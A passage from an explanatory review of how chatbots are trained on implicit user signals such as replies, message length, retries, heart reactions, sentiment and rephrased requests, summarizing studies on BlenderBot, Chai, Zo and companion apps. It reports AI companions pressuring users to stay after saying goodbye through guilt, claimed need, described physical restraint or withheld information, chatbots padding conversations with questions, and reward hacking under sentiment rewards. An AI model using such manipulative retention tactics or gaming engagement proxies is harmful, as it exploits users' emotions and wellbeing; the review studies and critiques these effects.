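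But GPT-3.5's error rates may have differed between signals. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Crayton asked six models about films, cities and scientists that don't exist, then followed up with either a neutral request to reconsider or some kind of pressure. An automatic scorer labeled which responses made unsupported claims. It did well overall, with an F1 score of 0.916 out of 1. Yet on 300 matched cases, its labels showed a 9.3-point difference between the neutral request and one type of pressure, while labels from the language model Crayton used as a reference showed only 2.3 points.

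The BlenderBot labels could have a similar bias. GPT-3.5 might fail to flag a contentious opinion in a cheerful sentence full of exclamation marks, which would exaggerate the benefit of the joy signal. People would need to label a sample of responses from each signal to check for this bias, because an overall check on 50 examples can't reveal it.

Pang and colleagues also recalculated each signal's net win rate after removing comparisons in which the reranked response was labeled off-topic, controversial, unfriendly or insincere. The rate rose from 12 to 15.9 points for the 20-word signal and from 9.5 to 16.8 for joy. They take this as a reason to combine such signals with safeguards.

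That suggestion is sensible, but the measured benefit is inflated because the filter removed bad responses only from the reranked side. Even random selection would probably have gained from this. A fairer test would apply the same filter to both sides and replace each removed response with the next-best candidate, as a real chatbot would have to do.

### What the crowdworkers were asked

The crowdworkers' instructions defined a good response as "sensible, engaging, and friendly". This definition favors the sentiment and joy signals, which selected for friendly responses. It doesn't mention accuracy or usefulness, so a pleasant response with a false claim could easily win. A different definition might have changed the order of the signals, especially since their net win rates were close.

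Friendliness can't fully explain the ranking, because the 20-word signal came first despite producing twice as many unfriendly responses as the joy signal. Unfriendly responses were uncommon under both signals, so most comparisons must have depended on something else.

The crowdworkers also judged only one response at a time, in conversations they hadn't taken part in. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that judging isolated responses misses problems that develop over several turns, such as repetition. One question about the user's weekend seems friendly, but a bot that ends message after message with a question may become tiresome. The researchers trained the classifiers on organic users' reactions but never asked organic users whether the result was better.

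### A mild form of optimization

The results come from one round of reranking and one small model, which was from an earlier release, ParlAI's *SeeKeR*. Its strengths and faults probably differed from those of the larger BlenderBot that users had reacted to. A larger model might produce better candidates, or it might be better at finding responses that provoke a reply.

Reranking also limits how far a signal can change the bot. If the model produces a response once in 1,000 attempts, that response will be among 20 candidates in at most about one in 50 conversations, so the bot can't give it more often than that, however highly the classifier scores it. Researchers measure the overall change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the new system's responses have the same probabilities as the old one's. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives the upper limit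 on this divergence when choosing the best of N candidates as log(N) − (N − 1)/N, which is about 2.05 for 20 candidates, using natural logarithms.

Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and Lambert notes that it typically moves a model much further from its starting point than reranking does. Responses that the original model rarely gave could become common. If the rise in controversy under "replied" is real, reinforcement learning on the same signal might produce a larger rise. It might also teach the model to get replies in ways that never appeared among the 20 candidates. The BlenderBot experiment doesn't show how large either effect would be.

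Pang and colleagues also did not test what happens when a developer releases the reranked bot, collects new reactions and trains again. They suggest that repeating the process could correct the excess of questions, because users who were tired of questions would react badly. But that depends on the signal, since the 5-word rule would continue to reward questions if tired users still gave five-word answers.

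### Whether the labels themselves were right

The experiment evaluates each signal only through the responses it was eventually used to select, so it can't show whether a poor result came from bad labels or a bad classifier. A more direct test would be to have people rate the bot's messages from the logs and compare the ratings with what each user did next. This could show, for example, whether messages that drew 20-word replies were better than those that drew 19-word ones.

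Much of the data for this test already existed in Xu and colleagues' crowdworker ratings, which cover nearly 16,000 of the bot's messages from the same public release. Many of those messages had received a reply, so before training any classifiers, the researchers could have calculated how often each of the six rules agreed with the crowdworkers. They would have needed to weight the results, because Xu and colleagues deliberately included a large share of messages that users had liked or flagged.

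## Replies, message length and other measures of engagement

If people talk longer to chatbots they like, longer conversations should get better ratings. Amazon's Alexa Prize, a competition for social chatbots, made it possible to check this. People talked to a chatbot through a smart speaker for as long as they wanted and could then rate the whole conversation.

The relationship was weak. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* (2018) reports no detectable relationship between length and rating in the 2017 competition. *Entertaining and Opinionated but Too Controlling* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.18 for one chatbot in the 2018 competition, so length accounted for about 3% of the variation in ratings. The number of words in users' turns had a correlation of only 0.07 with ratings, but people spoke about three words at a time, which left little variation to measure.

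Developers kept using length as a measure of quality anyway. *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* justified this by noting that longer conversations contained more turns with positive comments from the user. But a long conversation has more turns for comments of any kind, so this correlation could easily appear even if people enjoyed short conversations just as much. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018), Amazon's researchers acknowledged that a chatbot can also lengthen conversations by misunderstanding people, who then have to repeat and correct themselves, but judged the effect negligible after looking at a random sample of conversations. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot* (2020) found no simple measure that tracked ratings better than the number of turns, but warned that judging chatbots by turn count could encourage redundant,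 annoying responses.

These were all social chatbots. When people want to get something done, a long conversation can be a bad sign. *Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021) gives banking chatbots as a case where people expect a quick result. Suppose someone whose bank transfer keeps failing replies after every unsuccessful suggestion and leaves when one works. BlenderBot's "replied" rule would label each failed suggestion 1 and the one that worked 0. The same person may also want a long conversation at one time and a short one at another. In *How Does Conversation Length Impact User's Satisfaction?* (2024), satisfaction rose with length for questions that suited a discussion, but one participant preferred the ordinary chatbot when they needed an answer quickly.

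### Conversation length and retention on Chai

Chai is an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors and fictional characters. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) tested several engagement signals on Chai's live users.

The first of the three main measures is mean conversation length, the average number of messages a user sends per session. The second is the retry rate, the share of the chatbot's responses that users asked the app to regenerate at least once. The third is day-30 retention, the share of new users who talk to the chatbot on the thirtieth day after their first conversation. A retry is an implicit signal even though it involves pressing a button, because the user presses it to get another response, not to rate the first one.

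Irvine and colleagues turned these measures into training labels using two rules. Under the continuation rule, a response gets a 1 if the user sends at least K more messages and a 0 otherwise. With K = 1 this is the same as BlenderBot's "replied" rule, but they got longer conversations with K = 2. Under the retry rule, a response gets a 0 if the user regenerated it and a 1 if not. They fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a small language model, to predict these labels from the response and the recent conversation. For each message, the chatbot, a 6-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on novels, generated four candidate responses, and the app reranked them using these predictions.

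In a thirty-day test, separate groups of new users got either no reward model or one of three reward models. The table gives the change relative to the group with no reward model.

| Reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | +23.6% | +12.1% ± 4.4 |
| Not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% ± 4.5 |
| Continue and not retry | +16.8% | +30.3% ± 4.5 |

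These are relative changes. If 10% of users whose chatbot had no reward model were still active on day 30, a 30% increase would bring that to 13%.

The continuation signal lengthened conversations the most but raised retention the least. Avoiding retries barely changed length and gave twice the retention gain, although Irvine and colleagues write in their abstract that longer conversations translate into higher retention. If the margins are standard errors, the two gains differ by about two standard errors, so the difference is probably real. The further gain from combining the signals could easily be chance.

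A retry may work better because it is a complaint about one particular response, while a conversation can end for reasons unrelated to the chatbot's last response. Adding one second of delay to each response shortened conversations by 3%, and adding two seconds shortened them by 6%. People who hadn't paid for the app could send only 70 messages a day, and many conversations stopped at exactly that point. Unless those users resumed the conversation later, the continuation rule would have counted the limit against the chatbot's last responses.

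Results with star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad responses matters more than finding excellent ones. A reward model trained to predict at least three stars out of four lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to predict four stars lengthened them by 1.2%.

A few conversations on Chai ran to thousands of messages, which made the average length unstable, so Irvine and colleagues left out every conversation with more than 100 messages. A change that extended a conversation from 90 messages to 110 would therefore remove it from the average.

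They also didn't ask anyone to judge the responses, and they didn't report whether the selected ones were friendlier, more accurate or more manipulative than the rest. They didn't test a selection method that ignored users' reactions, so some of the improvement may have come just from choosing among four candidates. Having four candidates can't explain the differences between the three reward models, but those differences concern only how much people used the app. People may have come back because they liked it more or because they found it harder to give up.

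### Long sessions and frequent sessions on Zo

Zo was a social chatbot that Microsoft ran from 2016 to 2019. In *Learning from a Generative AI Predecessor*, Brinkman and Grudin (2024) studied the complete logs of 2,000 of its users. They counted a new session whenever a user had been silent for more than 30 minutes, and defined an exchange as one user message and Zo's response.

Session length and number of sessions are both natural measures of engagement, but the tenth of users with the longest average sessions had fewer sessions than other users, and the tenth with the most sessions had shorter ones. A developer who rewarded long sessions might therefore be favoring the conversations of people who soon stopped coming back. Brinkman and Grudin ask whether shorter conversations would improve retention, but point out that this can't be determined from correlations.

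Part of the pattern may be a statistical artifact. Someone who talked to Zo only once, for three hours, has an average session length of three hours, while someone with fifty sessions almost certainly had some short ones that pull the average down. Users with few sessions will therefore be overrepresented among those with the longest averages, even if session length has no effect on whether people return. This doesn't explain why the most frequent users had shorter sessions than average.

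The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of user. A panel of judges read each log and decided what the person mainly wanted from Zo. The first three judges agreed on only 20% of users, but the resulting groups behaved very differently.

| Main motive | Sessions | Exchanges per session | Total exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romantic role-play | 10.2 | 40.4 | 224.2 |
| Friendship | 12.2 | 22.8 | 187.6 |
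| Trolling | 4.7 | 18.9 | 72.2 |
| General conversation | 4.0 | 17.7 | 60.0 |
| Games and other set skills | 3.3 | 7.5 | 40.0 |

People who treated Zo as a girlfriend or a friend had longer and more frequent sessions than most users. Trolls, who mainly wanted to trick Zo into writing something offensive, were more engaged by every measure in the table than people who just wanted to chat. A small group who did little but swear at Zo were also unusually engaged, and when it stopped responding to them for a while, they usually got angrier and kept typing. Some people only wanted Zo to roll dice for a game they were playing elsewhere. They got what they wanted in a few exchanges, but a reward based on length would rank those conversations among the worst.

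### When longer messages are a bad sign

Message length has a similar problem. The 20-word signal had the largest lead among crowdworkers judging BlenderBot's small talk, but people also write long messages when they are upset.

In *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation*, Zhu, Cahn and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict 39 aspects of users' later behavior on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI. These included how much users would write, whether they would agree with the chatbot and whether they would return. They then used different combinations of these predictions to choose responses in 1,500 simulated conversations, each continuing from the start of a real one. A separate model estimated how likely the user was to return.

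| Signal rewarded | Predicted retention | User messages showing distress | Words per user message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message length | −1.1 points | +2.4 points | +3.2 |
| User's agreement or disagreement | +1.0 points | −1.8 points | −2.9 |
| Predicted return | +0.8 points | +0.1 points | +0.4 |

Rewarding length made the simulated users write more, but much of what they added was distress and rumination, and they became less likely to return. Rewarding agreement had the opposite effects. Zhu and colleagues don't regard the fall in distress as an improvement, because the users were also writing less and so probably disclosing less. Neither longer nor shorter messages reliably indicate that a support chatbot is helping.

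Rewarding the predicted return directly achieved little because the prediction hardly varied between candidate responses. Whether someone comes back next week depends mostly on the person and their circumstances. Zhu and colleagues did better with a weighted combination of 26 signals, and a chatbot trained on it improved retention in a live test. The three results in the table come only from simulated users. But in earlier comparisons where both the simulation and the live test showed a significant change, the simulation correctly predicted whether retention would rise or fall 86% of the time.

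### Staying after saying goodbye

None of this evidence shows why any particular person kept talking. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines the moment just after a user says they are leaving, when their intention is clear.

The researchers first tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, playing the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers classified the companions' replies. One app, Flourish, which focuses on wellbeing, never pressured the user to stay. The other five did so in 37.4% of their replies overall, from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some companions complained that the user was leaving too soon, and others claimed to need the user or described physically holding them back. The test doesn't show whether the companies had optimized for engagement,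 written this behavior into the companions' instructions or used models that had learned it from fiction.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of these tactics on 1,161 US adults. Each talked to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye as instructed, and received one of six replies at random. They could then leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Companion's reply to the goodbye | Further messages | Further time |
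|---|---|---|
| Wishes the user a peaceful day | 0.23 | 16 seconds |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 0.93 | 42 seconds |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 0.98 | 43 seconds |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 1.46 | 55 seconds |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds |
| Mentions one more thing it wants to tell them | 3.60 | 98 seconds |

All five kinds of pressure led people to send more messages, but apparently not because they were enjoying themselves. Participants rated how angry, curious and guilty the reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Anger helped explain the extra messages under every kind of pressure, and curiosity helped explain them when the companion held something back. Enjoyment and guilt explained none of the increase. Participants gave these ratings after the conversation, so the ratings are weaker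 evidence than the message counts, which come from randomly assigned groups. But a second experiment with 1,160 people found the same pattern. The promise of one more thing raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale and left expected enjoyment almost unchanged at about 57.

The content of the messages also shows that people may reply without wanting to continue. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which the person wrote back after a companion chatbot pressured them to stay. In 75.4% of the conversations, the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and one offered to talk again that evening to a companion that had just described grabbing their arm. The "replied" rule would label the companion's message a success in all 250 conversations.

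Measuring retention as well would probably catch some of these tactics. When another 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges and imagined using the app, their average intention to quit was 46 out of 100 after a neutral goodbye, 70 after the companion claimed to exist only for them and 74 after it grabbed their arm. But it was only 43 after the companion promised one more thing, the tactic that had kept people longest. A developer who measured both conversation length and retention might not notice a problem with that tactic.

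AI companions can also prolong conversations before the user says goodbye. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. The companions kept ending their messages with questions, even when the conversation had reached a natural stopping point. BlenderBot also asked more questions when Meta selected its responses to get replies or longer messages from users, but the interviews don't show how the companies had trained these companions.

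Long conversations can accompany serious harm. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analyzed the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Conversations tended to continue more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as they did otherwise, and over 50% longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply involved may have been more likely to prompt them.

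People can also keep wanting to continue with a chatbot as they come to enjoy it less. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 UK adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, randomly varying how hard it tried to build a relationship. People at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but this advantage shrank to 4 points by the twentieth conversation. Across all versions, 23% of people came to like the chatbot less while growing sadder about parting from it. The relationship-seeking versions didn't measurably improve emotional or social health. These results suggest that users who return aren't necessarily happier, though participants had agreed to a fixed schedule, so the experiment doesn't show who would have come back unprompted.

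### Why hearts end conversations

Heart reactions had almost the opposite effect from replies. Han and colleagues trained two versions of Meta's assistant with different weights on attracting hearts and the same weights on helpfulness and safety. They compared both with a version trained without hearts.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per message | Responses containing "bye" | Average helpfulness score |
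|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.72% | 1.53 |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | 1.46 |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | 1.28 |

Both heart-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline did. In one conversation, a user typed gibberish several times, and the assistant said goodbye after each message.

The difference comes from where in a conversation each signal tends to appear. The "replied" rule favors questions over farewells because people answer questions but usually don't reply to a farewell. People often use hearts to end a conversation warmly. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart, so the reward model learned to favor farewells.

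Suppose someone thanks a chatbot for a good recipe. A reward model trained on replies will probably give a higher score to "What are you making for dessert?", and one trained on heart reactions will probably give a higher score to "Enjoy your dinner, bye!" The user is equally happy with the recipe either way. Each reward model has learned what tends to happen at a certain stage of a conversation and scores it as if it were a sign of quality. Training the chatbot to raise that score then pushes it toward that stage, so it asks a question when the user is finished or says goodbye when they aren't.

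However, the increase in messages containing "bye" can explain only a little of the rise in hearts. If these messages remained twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by about 2%. Most of the 28% rise must have come from something else, such as the more cheerful tone or closing messages that didn't use the word.

Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlated with retention. A user whose share of hearted messages on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of being active in the second week. That doesn't mean a chatbot trained to attract hearts will keep more users, and Han and colleagues don't report retention for the trained versions.

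A developer could try to remove the bias by leaving closing messages out of the training data, but these are hard to identify because most people just stop writing without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of chatbot conversations for common farewells and found them in only 12% to 23% of conversations. Han and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, rewarding a response for receiving a heart only when a separate model also rates it as helpful. This should allow the chatbot to say goodbye when the user is ready to leave and discourage it from doing so when they aren't.

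## Sentiment and emotion in the next message

A sentiment classifier can distinguish "Thanks, that's perfect" from "No, that's wrong", while a signal based on word count treats them alike because both are three words long. But sentiment is how positive or negative a message is, and satisfaction depends on whether the response gave the person what they wanted. People sometimes write cheerfully after a useless response or miserably after a good one.

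### Turning a message into a number

A classifier gives a message o one probability for each category it knows, and the developer combines these into a score. Two early experiments at MIT relied on DeepMoji, a model that predicts which of 64 common emojis would accompany a piece of text. The score was a weighted sum:

s(o) = w₁p₁(o) + w₂p₂(o) + … + w₆₄p₆₄(o)

Here pₖ(o) is the probability of emoji k and wₖ is its weight, which the researchers set higher for happier emojis. Suppose a heart has a weight of 1, a blank face 0 and an angry face −1. If a message's probabilities for these emojis are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its score is 0.5.

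In speech, tone of voice helps too. Kim, Levy and Liu (2020), in *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations*, had annotators listen to people talking to Alexa Prize chatbots and rate each utterance from −3 to +3 on valence (how positive the speaker sounded in general) and satisfaction (how satisfied they sounded with Alexa). Averaged over a conversation, valence had a correlation of 0.26 with the user's own rating at the end, and satisfaction 0.28. Both are somewhat higher than the 0.18 correlation between conversation length and user rating for one chatbot in the same competition. For single utterances the correlations were only about 0.1, partly because one rating for a whole conversation can't reflect every response in it.

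### How sentiment misleads

Some messages are negative because of their subject. If someone tells a chatbot that their dog has died, even a kind response will probably get a sad reply. *EmoWOZ* (Feng, Lubis and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by labeling emotions by cause in 83,617 user messages from conversations about trains, hotels and similar services. Its annotators separated dissatisfaction with the operator from, for example, fear after a robbery. Emotions about events appeared in only 1.6% of messages, compared with 27% for satisfaction or dissatisfaction with the operator. Sad topics are therefore a minor problem for a booking service, but probably a larger one for companion and mental health chatbots.

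Politeness can make users' messages look more positive than the users feel. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (Labat, Demeester and Hoste, 2025), 179 people contacted what they believed was a customer service chatbot. Human operators wrote its messages and steered some conversations toward a bad ending. Afterward, the participants labeled their own emotions in their first conversation, and three outside annotators labeled the same messages. Of the messages that either the participant or an annotator marked as grateful, 56% were marked only by the annotator and 28% by both. The annotators probably relied on phrases like "thank you". Participants also often expressed gratitude when the chatbot referred them elsewhere, which may just have been a polite way to end the conversation, so a chatbot rewarded for positive replies could learn to refer customers elsewhere.

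Dissatisfaction is harder to detect than satisfaction because people often express it in neutral words. Feng and colleagues trained a classifier that saw only the user's message. Its F1 score, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, was 88.8 out of 100 for satisfaction but 35.1 for dissatisfaction. The dissatisfaction score rose to 61.7 when the classifier also saw the earlier conversation. In one case, a customer gave the departure time for a taxi and the system asked for an arrival time. The customer replied, "I just mentioned that I would like to leave by 9:15 please." All five models in the study labeled this reply neutral.

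Very short replies are easy to misread. A text classifier may label "no" as negative even when the user is only answering the chatbot's question. Sarcasm can also mislead classifiers, although DeepMoji did well on standard tests of sarcasm detection.

### Training chatbots on users' moods

For *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019), Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues put more than 40 chatbots online and collected 14,232 pairs of user messages and responses. They then trained new chatbots on a mixture of rewards computed from the conversations. For *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning* (2020), Jaques, Shen and colleagues repeated the work with 45,179 pairs. This time they compared 30 possible rewards with users' upvotes and downvotes and kept eight that seemed to match. They left out conversation length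 because it was no greater for upvoted responses.

| Reward computed from | 2019 study | 2020 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| User's replies | Sentiment, improvement in sentiment, laughter, words written, conversation length (70% of the weight) | Sentiment, laughter (20%) |
| Similarity between the user's and chatbot's text | Meaning (14%) | Meaning, wording (30%) |
| Chatbot's own text | Questions (16%) | Questions, sentiment, avoiding two kinds of repetition (50%) |

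A chatbot can earn the rewards in the last row whatever the user thinks, so the follow-up's combined reward depended much less on users' reactions.

Both studies used offline reinforcement learning, in which a model learns only from stored conversations, so the researchers could check each chatbot before anyone talked to it. Their method, a form of Q-learning, estimates the total future reward from each of 20,000 possible next words, and the chatbot favors words with high estimates. Most possible continuations never appear in the stored conversations, so many estimates are unreliable, and choosing the highest favors overestimates. To counter this, the researchers calculated each estimate five times, with different parts of the network switched off at random, and used the lowest.

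They also penalized the chatbot for drifting away from the original language model. For each word a in context s, the quantity to maximize was:

r(s, a)/c + log p(a|s) − log π(a|s)

Here r is the reward, p is the word's probability under the original model, π is its probability under the new one, and c sets the balance between reward and drift. Suppose the new model gives a 50% probability to a word that the original gave 0.1%. The two logarithmic terms then sum to about −6.2, so the word is worth choosing only if it brings a large reward. On average, these terms equal the negative of the KL divergence from the original model.

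Without the penalty, the 2019 chatbot asked a question in every message and always wrote as much as it could, producing nonsense such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, its language was more realistic, polite and cheerful.

Paid workers then talked to the chatbots and rated them from 1 to 7 on quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, for a total between 5 and 35. The 2019 test had 90 workers and the 2020 test had 80. The table shows the 2020 results. User reactions combine measures such as sentiment and laughter on a scale where 0 is average.

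| Chatbot | User reactions | Diversity rating | Total rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.04 | 4.05 | 16.03 |
| Trained without drift penalty | 0.01 | 1.15 | 8.70 |
| Trained with drift penalty | 0.10 | 2.65 | 12.18 |
| Same, with a less optimistic estimate of future reward | 0.25 | 2.30 | 11.30 |

The chatbot that got the most positive reactions had a total rating almost five points below the original model's, which looks like reward hacking. But sentiment may not have been the wrong reward, since most of the combined reward came from other signals and the trained chatbots repeated themselves more. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the chatbots had too little training data and so stuck to a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.

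Training on one reward at a time gives a better idea of what sentiment contributed. In 2019, the chatbot trained on user sentiment had the highest total rating, 15.40, compared with 13.00 for one trained on upvotes and downvotes. In 2020, the two scored almost the same, 14.40 and 14.53. The highest total that year, 15.48, went to a chatbot trained to avoid repetition, which requires no information from users. Most of these differences are within the margins of error.

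Jaques and colleagues acknowledged in a 2019 footnote that none of the rewards improved on the original model's ratings. In the appendix to the follow-up, the original model's total was 18.59, about three points above that of the chatbot trained on user sentiment. Reranking by joy, a milder form of optimization, later gave better results with BlenderBot.

### Predicting sentiment to judge responses

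Sentiment can also be used to train an automatic judge. In *What is wrong with you?*, Ghazarian, Hedayatnia and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to predict the sentiment of the user's next message from the conversation and the chatbot's response. The training data came from 6,215 Alexa Prize conversations. Sentiment was scored from −3 to +3, based on both words and tone of voice. In another version, they added 1 to the score if the user continued the conversation. For comparison, they trained a third model on annotators' judgments of the responses in 500 conversations.

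They then compared the models' scores with annotators' ratings of individual responses in three other sets of conversations.

| Model trained on | Alexa users | Paid testers of the Alexa chatbot | Written conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-message sentiment | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Sentiment and whether the user continued | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Annotators' judgments | 0.29 | 0.23 | −0.01 |

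The highest of these correlations, 0.35, accounts for only about 12% of the variation in ratings. But five existing automatic measures did worse, with correlations between −0.11 and 0.11. The models trained on sentiment also worked on written conversations, where the model trained on annotators' judgments failed.

Ghazarian and colleagues used the written conversations only to test the finished judge. They trained it with sentiment scores taken from speech. When they tried scoring sentiment from text alone, they ran into problems such as the misread "no". A developer with only typed messages would probably get noisier labels.

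### Annotators and users disagree

The ratings in that comparison came from annotators, who may not know how the user felt. Ghazarian and colleagues also had ratings of whole conversations from both annotators and users, so the two sets could be compared directly.

| Average over the conversation | Correlation with annotators' overall rating | Correlation with user's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' judgments of each response | 0.50 | 0.16 |
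| Sentiment of the user's messages | 0.48 | 0.38 |

The two measures appear to match the annotators' ratings equally well, but sentiment matches the users' ratings much better. Users' ratings are noisy, but noise alone can't explain the 0.16, because sentiment had a higher correlation with the same ratings. Ghazarian and colleagues suggest that the annotators missed the tone of voice because they worked from transcripts. Users may also have forgotten earlier parts of the spoken conversation.

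Other studies found similar gaps. In the customer service experiment, Labat and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The annotators' agreement with each other was 0.61, but their agreement with the participants' own labels averaged 0.21. When Kim and colleagues asked annotators to guess how satisfied Alexa users had been, the guesses correlated at 0.22 with the users' ratings.

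Annotators may therefore agree closely because they all interpret the same polite phrase in the same way. A developer who checks a sentiment signal only against their labels may be measuring how well it matches an outsider's impression. Users' own reports are the better standard for satisfaction, but careful outside checks are better for accuracy. Annotators can look up whether an answer is true, while a user who believes a false answer may thank the chatbot for it.

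### Dissatisfaction reported by users

In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested how well a user's next message reveals the user's self-reported dissatisfaction. They used 107 English conversations in which people had marked the ChatGPT responses that dissatisfied them. Of the 824 user messages they analyzed, 147 (17.8%) came right after such a response and counted as dissatisfied, even if the wording contained no complaint.

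Accuracy is misleading when one label is this rare, so Saito and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve instead. A detector gives each message a score and flags those above a threshold. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are dissatisfied, and recall is the share of dissatisfied messages that the detector flags. Lowering the threshold catches more dissatisfied messages but usually adds false alarms. The curve shows the precision at each level of recall, and the area under it is the average precision across those levels. Random scores would give a precision of about 17.8% at every threshold, which is therefore the chance level for the area, and a perfect detector would reach 100%.

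The researchers compared small language models trained to classify messages, GPT-5.1 prompted to do the same, and anomaly detection, which looks for unusual messages. One anomaly detector, the local outlier factor, represents each message as a point in space and measures how isolated it is compared with its neighbors. They tested each method on four different inputs. The table shows selected results, averaged over five random splits of the data into training and test sets.

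| Method | ChatGPT's response only | User's next message only | Response and next message | User's previous and next messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, trained | 32.0% | 33.1% | 33.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 23.7% |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9% | 26.1% | 20.7% | 26.0% |
| Local outlier factor, OpenAI embeddings | 26.2% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 32.8% |

The best average precision, about 33%, is clearly above chance but still weak. At that level, about two in three flagged messages are false alarms. These methods targeted dissatisfaction specifically, so a general sentiment classifier, which measures only tone, would probably not do much better.

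BERT-small did almost as well using ChatGPT's response alone as it did using the user's reaction to it. The reaction added almost nothing for this model, though results varied too much across data splits to rule out a modest benefit. Messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test sets, so the trained models may have done better by recognizing topics or writing styles.

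GPT-5.1 benefited more from the user's message but did worse when it also saw the preceding response. In one example, ChatGPT explained how to write a search function, and the user's next message was the name of another function, `displaySearchResults(results)`. When GPT-5.1 saw both, it wrongly labeled the message as dissatisfied, perhaps because it took the change of subject as a bad sign. Its instructions were to report dissatisfaction whenever the user might be dissatisfied, which could also have led to false alarms. It had to give a yes-or-no label, which may have put it at a disadvantage on a measure of how well it ranked messages by degree of dissatisfaction.

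Comparing the user's message with their previous one raised the local outlier factor from 20.0% to 32.8%. This helped especially with short messages and sudden changes in style. One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop selling Apple Watches, received a long one, and replied "SHORTER". The word has no obvious sentiment, but it is easier to interpret next to the original request. The dissatisfied messages that this comparison made easier to detect averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for those that stood out under all three inputs containing the user's message. The comparison didn't help when the style stayed the same, as when a user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more".

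The benefit of the previous message didn't carry over clearly to Polish, Spanish or Japanese. This may reflect differences in how people express dissatisfaction, but the samples were tiny, with only six dissatisfied messages in Spanish.

Even these results leave out many dissatisfied users. Saito and colleagues excluded 50 of the original 157 English conversations because the user left right after a dissatisfying response. A sentiment classifier has no message to score in those cases, but BlenderBot's "replied" rule would correctly label all 50 responses as bad.

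## Rephrased and repeated requests

Repeating a request suggests that the first response failed, even when the user is calm and a sentiment classifier would find little sign of dissatisfaction. *On the use of expectations for detecting and repairing human-machine miscommunication* describes an automatic railway information line whose Italian callers, when misunderstood, often repeated themselves more loudly instead of saying "no." *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work on web search also treated a similar query soon after the first as a sign of dissatisfaction.

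### Detecting a second attempt

The simplest detectors look for two similar requests close together in time. *Predicting Causes of Reformulation in Intelligent Assistants* (Sano, Kaji and Sassano, 2017) measures similarity by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one request into the other, adjusted for length. Ignoring spaces, "what's up" is only three changes away from "whatsapp", even though the two share no words.

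Sano and colleagues sampled 1,000 pairs of similar but not identical requests from the logs of Yahoo Japan's assistant. The two requests in each pair were made no more than 30 minutes apart. One of the assistant's developers then worked out what had gone wrong with the first request in each pair.

| Problem with the first attempt | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 38.7% |
| Speech recognition error | 31.7% |
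| Misinterpreted request | 17.3% |
| Unsuitable reply | 5.1% |
| Unsupported action or failed outside service | 1.3% |
| Input that made no sense | 5.9% |

Nearly four in ten of these apparent second attempts followed a correct response. A user might ask for today's weather and then tomorrow's, or turn the Wi-Fi on and later off. The type of change doesn't reliably separate these cases from failures. For example, users added words in 27.1% of the pairs with no error and 27.9% of those with a misinterpreted request.

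The signal also misses some failures. Unsupported actions caused 1.4% of the errors in this sample, but 14% in an earlier study that counted errors whether or not the user tried again. Sano and colleagues infer that people usually give up once they learn that an assistant can't do something.

A developer can also check whether the second attempt succeeded. If it did, the pair of attempts is stronger evidence that the first response was wrong, and the second response suggests what the right one would have been.

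### How Alexa learned from second attempts

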